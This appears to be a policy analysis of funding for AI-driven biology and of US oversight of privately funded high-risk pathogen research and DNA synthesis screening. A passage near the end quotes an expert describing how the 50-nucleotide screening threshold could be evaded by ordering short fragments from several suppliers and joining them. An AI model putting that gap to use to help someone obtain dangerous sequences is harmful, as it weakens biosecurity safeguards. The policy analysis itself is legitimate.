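RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, has the most varied list of funders. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens et al., 2023) acknowledges support from NSF, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (part of the Defense Department), HHMI, Microsoft and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, among others. Most of the work took place in the University of Washington laboratory of David Baker, who later cofounded Xaira. The laboratory's institute released a faster version, RFdiffusion3, as open-source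 software in December 2025, so companies can build on it without paying for the original research.

Three of these four families count as private if "private" means that the main developer was a company or philanthropic institute, but none do if it means that no federal money supported the developers or the data they used. A definition based on who paid for most of the work would be more sensible, but authors rarely state how much each funder gave.

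Donated computing is especially hard to value because a paper may acknowledge computing credits without giving their price. Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the top of the range it found for biological models, costs in the high millions of dollars. A gift of that size could exceed the grants that paid the scientists.

Publicly funded data support many lesser-known models too. Of the 1,009 models in Epoch AI's database with information on training data, 159 used the Protein Data Bank and 93 used UniProt. Including the full historical cost of those archives would make almost any protein model look publicly funded, while leaving it out treats the data as free. Leaving it out is better for measuring oversight, because downloading a public database doesn't give a company any duties under the July 2026 policy.

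Private data may become more important. NTI reports that Isomorphic attributes large gains in its drug-design system to data and methods it has not released. If the best models come to depend on such data, less of their ability will come from public databases, and outsiders will find it harder to learn who paid for the other data.

### AI companies that do their own biology

General AI companies, which once sold tools to biologists, now run biological projects themselves. According to NTI, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which operates automated laboratories. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to a limited group of users including Amgen and Moderna. Anthropic has partnerships with HHMI and the Allen Institute.

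In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 copies of its Claude model, working as agents, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic, whose main business is software, paid for the work. The system's function was unknown as of early October, according to CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

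Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Claude's reported discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that Anthropic said it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

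The dispute affects who should get credit for funding the discovery. If the agents found the system independently, Anthropic paid for the search, though others paid to collect the DNA sequences. If the Copenhagen team's ideas shaped the result, the team's funders also paid for part of it. The public evidence doesn't settle which happened.

Official statistics could easily misclassify the cost of the search, because Anthropic could report it to the federal business survey as AI, biotechnology, both or neither. The search would also not appear in NIH's records or in any list of biotechnology funding rounds. As AI companies do more biology, those records and lists will miss a growing amount of private work.

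The search was computational, so the July 2026 policy would not have prohibited it, regardless of who paid for it. How the policy applied to any laboratory work on the enzymes would depend on whether the institution doing that work had federal life-science money.

### Why there is no defensible private share

The federal definitions alone prevent a useful estimate of the private share. If private organizations had hypothetically spent $5 billion on AI for biology in fiscal 2025, their share would be 95 percent measured against NIH's core AI budget, but 44 percent measured against all NIH projects with a substantive AI role. Adding DOE and NSF spending would lower both figures, but neither agency's total separates biology from other fields.

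Private spending is even less certain. The federal business survey reports AI and biotechnology separately, and its 2022 totals are consistent with anything from zero to about $9 billion of spending on work that involves both. Funding rounds and multi-year promises can't narrow that range, because they don't show what organizations spent in the United States in a given year. The survey data also predate much of the recent investment.

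The comparison might be possible if NCSES asked companies how much of their AI research was for biology and federal agencies reported their own spending under the same definition. Both figures would need to count only the part of each project that involves AI, and to separate the development of biological models from routine uses such as reading medical scans. Philanthropies would need a similar survey, since many of their largest commitments cover several years and several kinds of research.

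Even a reliable estimate of each source's share of funding would not show what share of the money is spent at institutions outside the federal rules. The surveys would also need to record whether each organization receives federal life-science money, because one small award can bring a company under the rules.

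## The 2026 duty to report privately funded high-risk research

The July 2026 policy creates the first federal mechanism that could directly count some privately funded high-risk biology. Institutions that receive federal life-science funds must report their privately funded DGOF and potential DGOF research every year. Institutions without such funds don't have to report, so the count will include some partly covered projects but no uncovered ones.

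### From the laboratory to the White House

Each institution must identify these projects itself and report them to the agency that provides most of its federal life-science money, which for most medical schools is probably NIH. The agency then includes the information in an annual report to the White House budget director, national security adviser and director of OSTP.

The institution's own files would hold the most detail, such as the agent, the planned changes and the sponsor. The United States Government policy does not list what an institution must send to its agency. It doesn't require the cost of each project, the name of the funder or the number of private projects that the institution checked. If a university reports three projects, the agency won't know whether the university checked 30 or 3,000. Institutions also don't have to report that they found no such projects, so a missing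 report could mean that an institution found nothing or that it never looked. Agencies could settle these points in their guidance.

Each institution reports to only one agency, so its projects should not appear in more than one agency's total. A project that two universities share could still be counted twice.

Agencies will treat the reports as "proprietary business information, as appropriate," and nothing requires them to publish even a total. The government-wide review body must issue a public report each year, but only on its recommendations about proposals for federal funding. The White House order of May 2025 had called for "a publicly available source of information" about the research that institutions report, including privately funded work where the law allows. Agencies could partly meet that aim by publishing the number of projects for each broad type of pathogen, without naming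 laboratories.

### What would distort the count

Institutions classify their own privately funded projects, with less outside checking than federal proposals receive. For a federal proposal, the lead scientist attests in writing whether the work meets either DGOF definition, the institution certifies that answer, and the agency reviews it. The review body may also audit up to 25 percent of negative answers each year. The policy describes no equivalent audit for privately funded projects.

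Key personnel on a federal proposal must disclose all their nonfederal research support, including donated materials. An agency could partly check an institution's annual report against these disclosures and ask about any private virology grant that seems to be missing from the report. This would not work for scientists who never seek federal money.

The breadth of the definitions matters at least as much as honest reporting. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports that in June 2025, NIH gave grantees less than two weeks to identify any work that met the order's definition, including unfunded collaborations. 虎嗅网's 2026 report on the new policy, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, says about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it would be very misleading to count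 the 40 projects as 40 possible pandemics.

The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), whose members come from companies and universities, had warned that institutions would interpret the order's definition inconsistently. In *DGOF Research elements of EO 14292*, Mackelprang (2025) wrote on its behalf that the phrase "significant societal consequences" could cover low-risk work on home tests for common viruses. EBRC suggested replacing the phrase with a list of agents or a set of biosafety levels, but the final policy adopted neither.

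Penalties could raise or lower the number of projects reported. An institution that violates its reporting duties may lose federal funding, so it has a reason to report doubtful cases. But the 2025 order may also forbid recipients of federal funding from conducting privately funded DGOF research, depending on how agencies read its certification clause. A university that labels a private project "DGOF" might therefore supply evidence against itself. It has a strong incentive to call the project "potential DGOF," or to decide that serious harm is too unlikely for either label. Mackelprang argued that penalties should be proportionate to the violation, with the loss of all federal funding reserved for significant negligence. Agencies could follow that advice because the policy sets only maximum penalties, and they might get more candid reports if they did.

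The duty could also discourage some companies from accepting federal money. If a vaccine firm turns down a small grant to avoid reporting its other projects, the duty no longer applies to those projects and they are left out of the count.

### More reports, less research

Suppose institutions with federal life-science money have 200 privately funded projects that meet one of the definitions. In the first year they recognize and report 30 percent of them. After a year of training they report 60 percent, although there are now only 180. They also report some projects that meet neither definition.

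| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that institutions should report | 200 | 180 |
| Correctly reported projects | 60 | 108 |
| Projects reported unnecessarily | 20 | 40 |
| Total reports | 80 | 148 |
| Similar projects at institutions with no duty to report | 50 | 90 |

The number of reports rises by 85 percent, while the research they are meant to count falls by 10 percent. The share of all these private projects at institutions with no duty to report grows from 20 to 33 percent, but this increase does not appear in the reports.

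Asking when each project began would help show why reports increased from the first year to the second. If many of the additional reports described projects already running in the first year, better reporting would explain much of the increase. Agencies could also send the same project descriptions to several institutions each year to see whether their reviewers had begun to apply the definitions more broadly.

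The ban on federal funding could increase the number of reports without increasing the amount of high-risk research. If an agency refuses to pay for a project and a foundation pays the university to do it instead, the project becomes reportable private research.

### The unfinished strategy for private research

Section 5 of the 2025 order gave OSTP 180 days, until November 1, 2025, to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" DGOF research conducted without federal funding. The strategy also had to cover other life-science research that could seriously harm society, and extend screening of synthetic DNA orders to buyers without federal funding. If OSTP lacked the legal authority for any part of this, it had to send the president a legislative proposal by the same date.

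The Congressional Research Service noted soon after the order that this went further than earlier policies. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that the 2024 policy did not regulate private research directly, but directed institutions with federal life-science money to apply similar oversight to privately funded scientists. The annual reporting duty builds on that approach. Section 5 was supposed to cover companies and institutes that the approach misses.

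The July 2026 policy appeared more than eight months after the section 5 deadline and contains no such strategy. A footnote assigns an interagency working group to explore further measures on private research but sets no completion date. OSTP may have sent the president a proposal without publishing it, but the footnote suggests that the main decisions had not yet been made.

The November 2026 policy on DNA synthesis also does not bind private buyers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it encourages screening of all orders but has no means of enforcing this for customers without federal funds. The policy came 15 months after the deadline set by the order.

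The July policy set several deadlines of its own:

| Deadline | Required action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 18, 2026 | Agencies establish the government-wide review body | Unclear from public documents |
| November 17, 2026 | Agencies issue guidance to institutions, and officials establish a list of foreign entities of concern | Unclear, with no guidance listed by Harvard in mid-November |
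| January 16, 2027 | Institutions set up review committees, contacts, training and procedures, and agencies add the new award terms | Not yet due |

The best evidence on the November deadline is Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers. The list still described the DGOF policy as awaiting agency guidance, though it included NIH's guidance on DNA screening, released on November 13. Its latest dated entry is from November 16, one day before the deadline, so it doesn't show that NIH missed it. NIH has said that flagged projects will stay on hold until both the guidance and the review body are in place, so an end to the pause would be a clear sign of progress.

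The policy also gives agencies two different deadlines for guidance, 120 days in one passage and 180 days (January 16, 2027) in another. Institutions would have 60 days to turn the guidance into working procedures under the earlier deadline, but no time under the later one.

No date is set for the first annual report on private projects. If institutions begin identifying them systematically in January 2027, the first full year of data would probably not reach the White House before 2028.

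### Other ways to find uncovered research

Three other sources could reach institutions that the annual reports leave out, though each would measure something different.

| Source | Would it reach institutions without federal life-science money? | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory registry | Yes, if registration were mandatory | Where laboratories are, who owns them and which pathogens they hold | Individual experiments, unless owners had to describe them |
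| DNA synthesis records | Some, because suppliers may screen all customers | Who ordered sequences linked to dangerous pathogens | The purpose of an order, and work that needs no synthetic DNA |
| New questions in federal business surveys | Yes, for companies | The amount of pathogen research at companies with and without federal funds | Nonprofit institutes, and possibly rare experiments |

A mandatory registry would fill the largest gap in existing laboratory counts, which depend on a list of agents or on voluntary answers. To identify laboratories outside federal oversight, it would also have to record each owner's federal funding. A new national body could run the registry. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a bipartisan commission created by Congress, has recommended a central federal entity for biosafety and biosecurity, and Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025)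 argued for an independent one in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*.

Extending NIH's existing rules would do much less. Biosafety committees must now post their minutes online, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, which could reveal some privately funded experiments. The draft rules would also require reports of any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including possible exposures. But both requirements are conditions of NIH support, so, like the annual reports, they miss institutions that receive none.

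Companies worry about protecting intellectual property, and Mackelprang warned that publishing too much could help hostile countries or show thieves where to find dangerous materials. These are good arguments against a public list of laboratories, but much weaker ones against a confidential registry that publishes only totals. The select agent program already collects this kind of information from companies. Mackelprang also asked that any system for private research build on companies' existing safety processes.

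Universities object more to the workload. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the 2024 policy placed "substantial new burdens" on them. Universities must already evaluate all their life-science research under the July policy, so a registry would add less work for them than for a company that has never had to do so. A short form limited to pathogen laboratories would reduce the work for both.

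Records of DNA orders could provide evidence sooner. Under the November policy, researchers with federal life-science funding will have to start buying synthetic DNA from certified suppliers by July 13, 2027, and machines that make it by October 11. The suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Many suppliers may screen private customers too. An analyst with access to the records could match customers to federal awards and count the companies without federal money that ordered sequences of concern.

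That number would help identify where to look for risky projects, but it wouldn't count them. A vaccine company might order one viral gene to make a harmless protein, while another firm might alter a live virus without ordering any DNA. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, points out that scientists have many ways to modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns in the same article that someone could order fragments shorter than 50 units from several suppliers and join them. The rules also don't apply to the many synthesis machines already in laboratories.

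Industry is unusually supportive of a wider mandate. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed a June 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers have a commercial reason to agree, since those that screen now compete with others that avoid the cost. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists among the risks deadlock in Congress and regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves.

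EBRC (2025) objected on more technical grounds that customer checks and record-keeping had no measurable standards. The November policy assigns the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for screening and verification, but only if funding is available. Bills in both chambers, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening requirements beyond federally funded buyers. The House bill was introduced on August 31 and was still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). If neither bill passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

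New survey questions would come closest to measuring the uncovered share. NCSES could ask companies how much they spend on research with human, animal or plant pathogens, whether they alter those pathogens in specified ways, and whether they hold a federal life-science award. NCSES keeps companies' answers confidential, so companies would risk less by answering candidly than they would in a report to a funding agency. However, regulators could not use the answers to inspect a particular laboratory.

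A sample survey can easily miss rare work. If 30 small companies without federal money alter pathogens, and each has a one-in-20 chance of selection, the chance that the survey includes none of them is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21 percent. If it includes one, the estimate would be 20 companies, and if it includes two, the estimate would be 40. NCSES could avoid this sampling error by sending the questions to every company known to do biotechnology R&D, though the smallest start-ups would need a separate survey.
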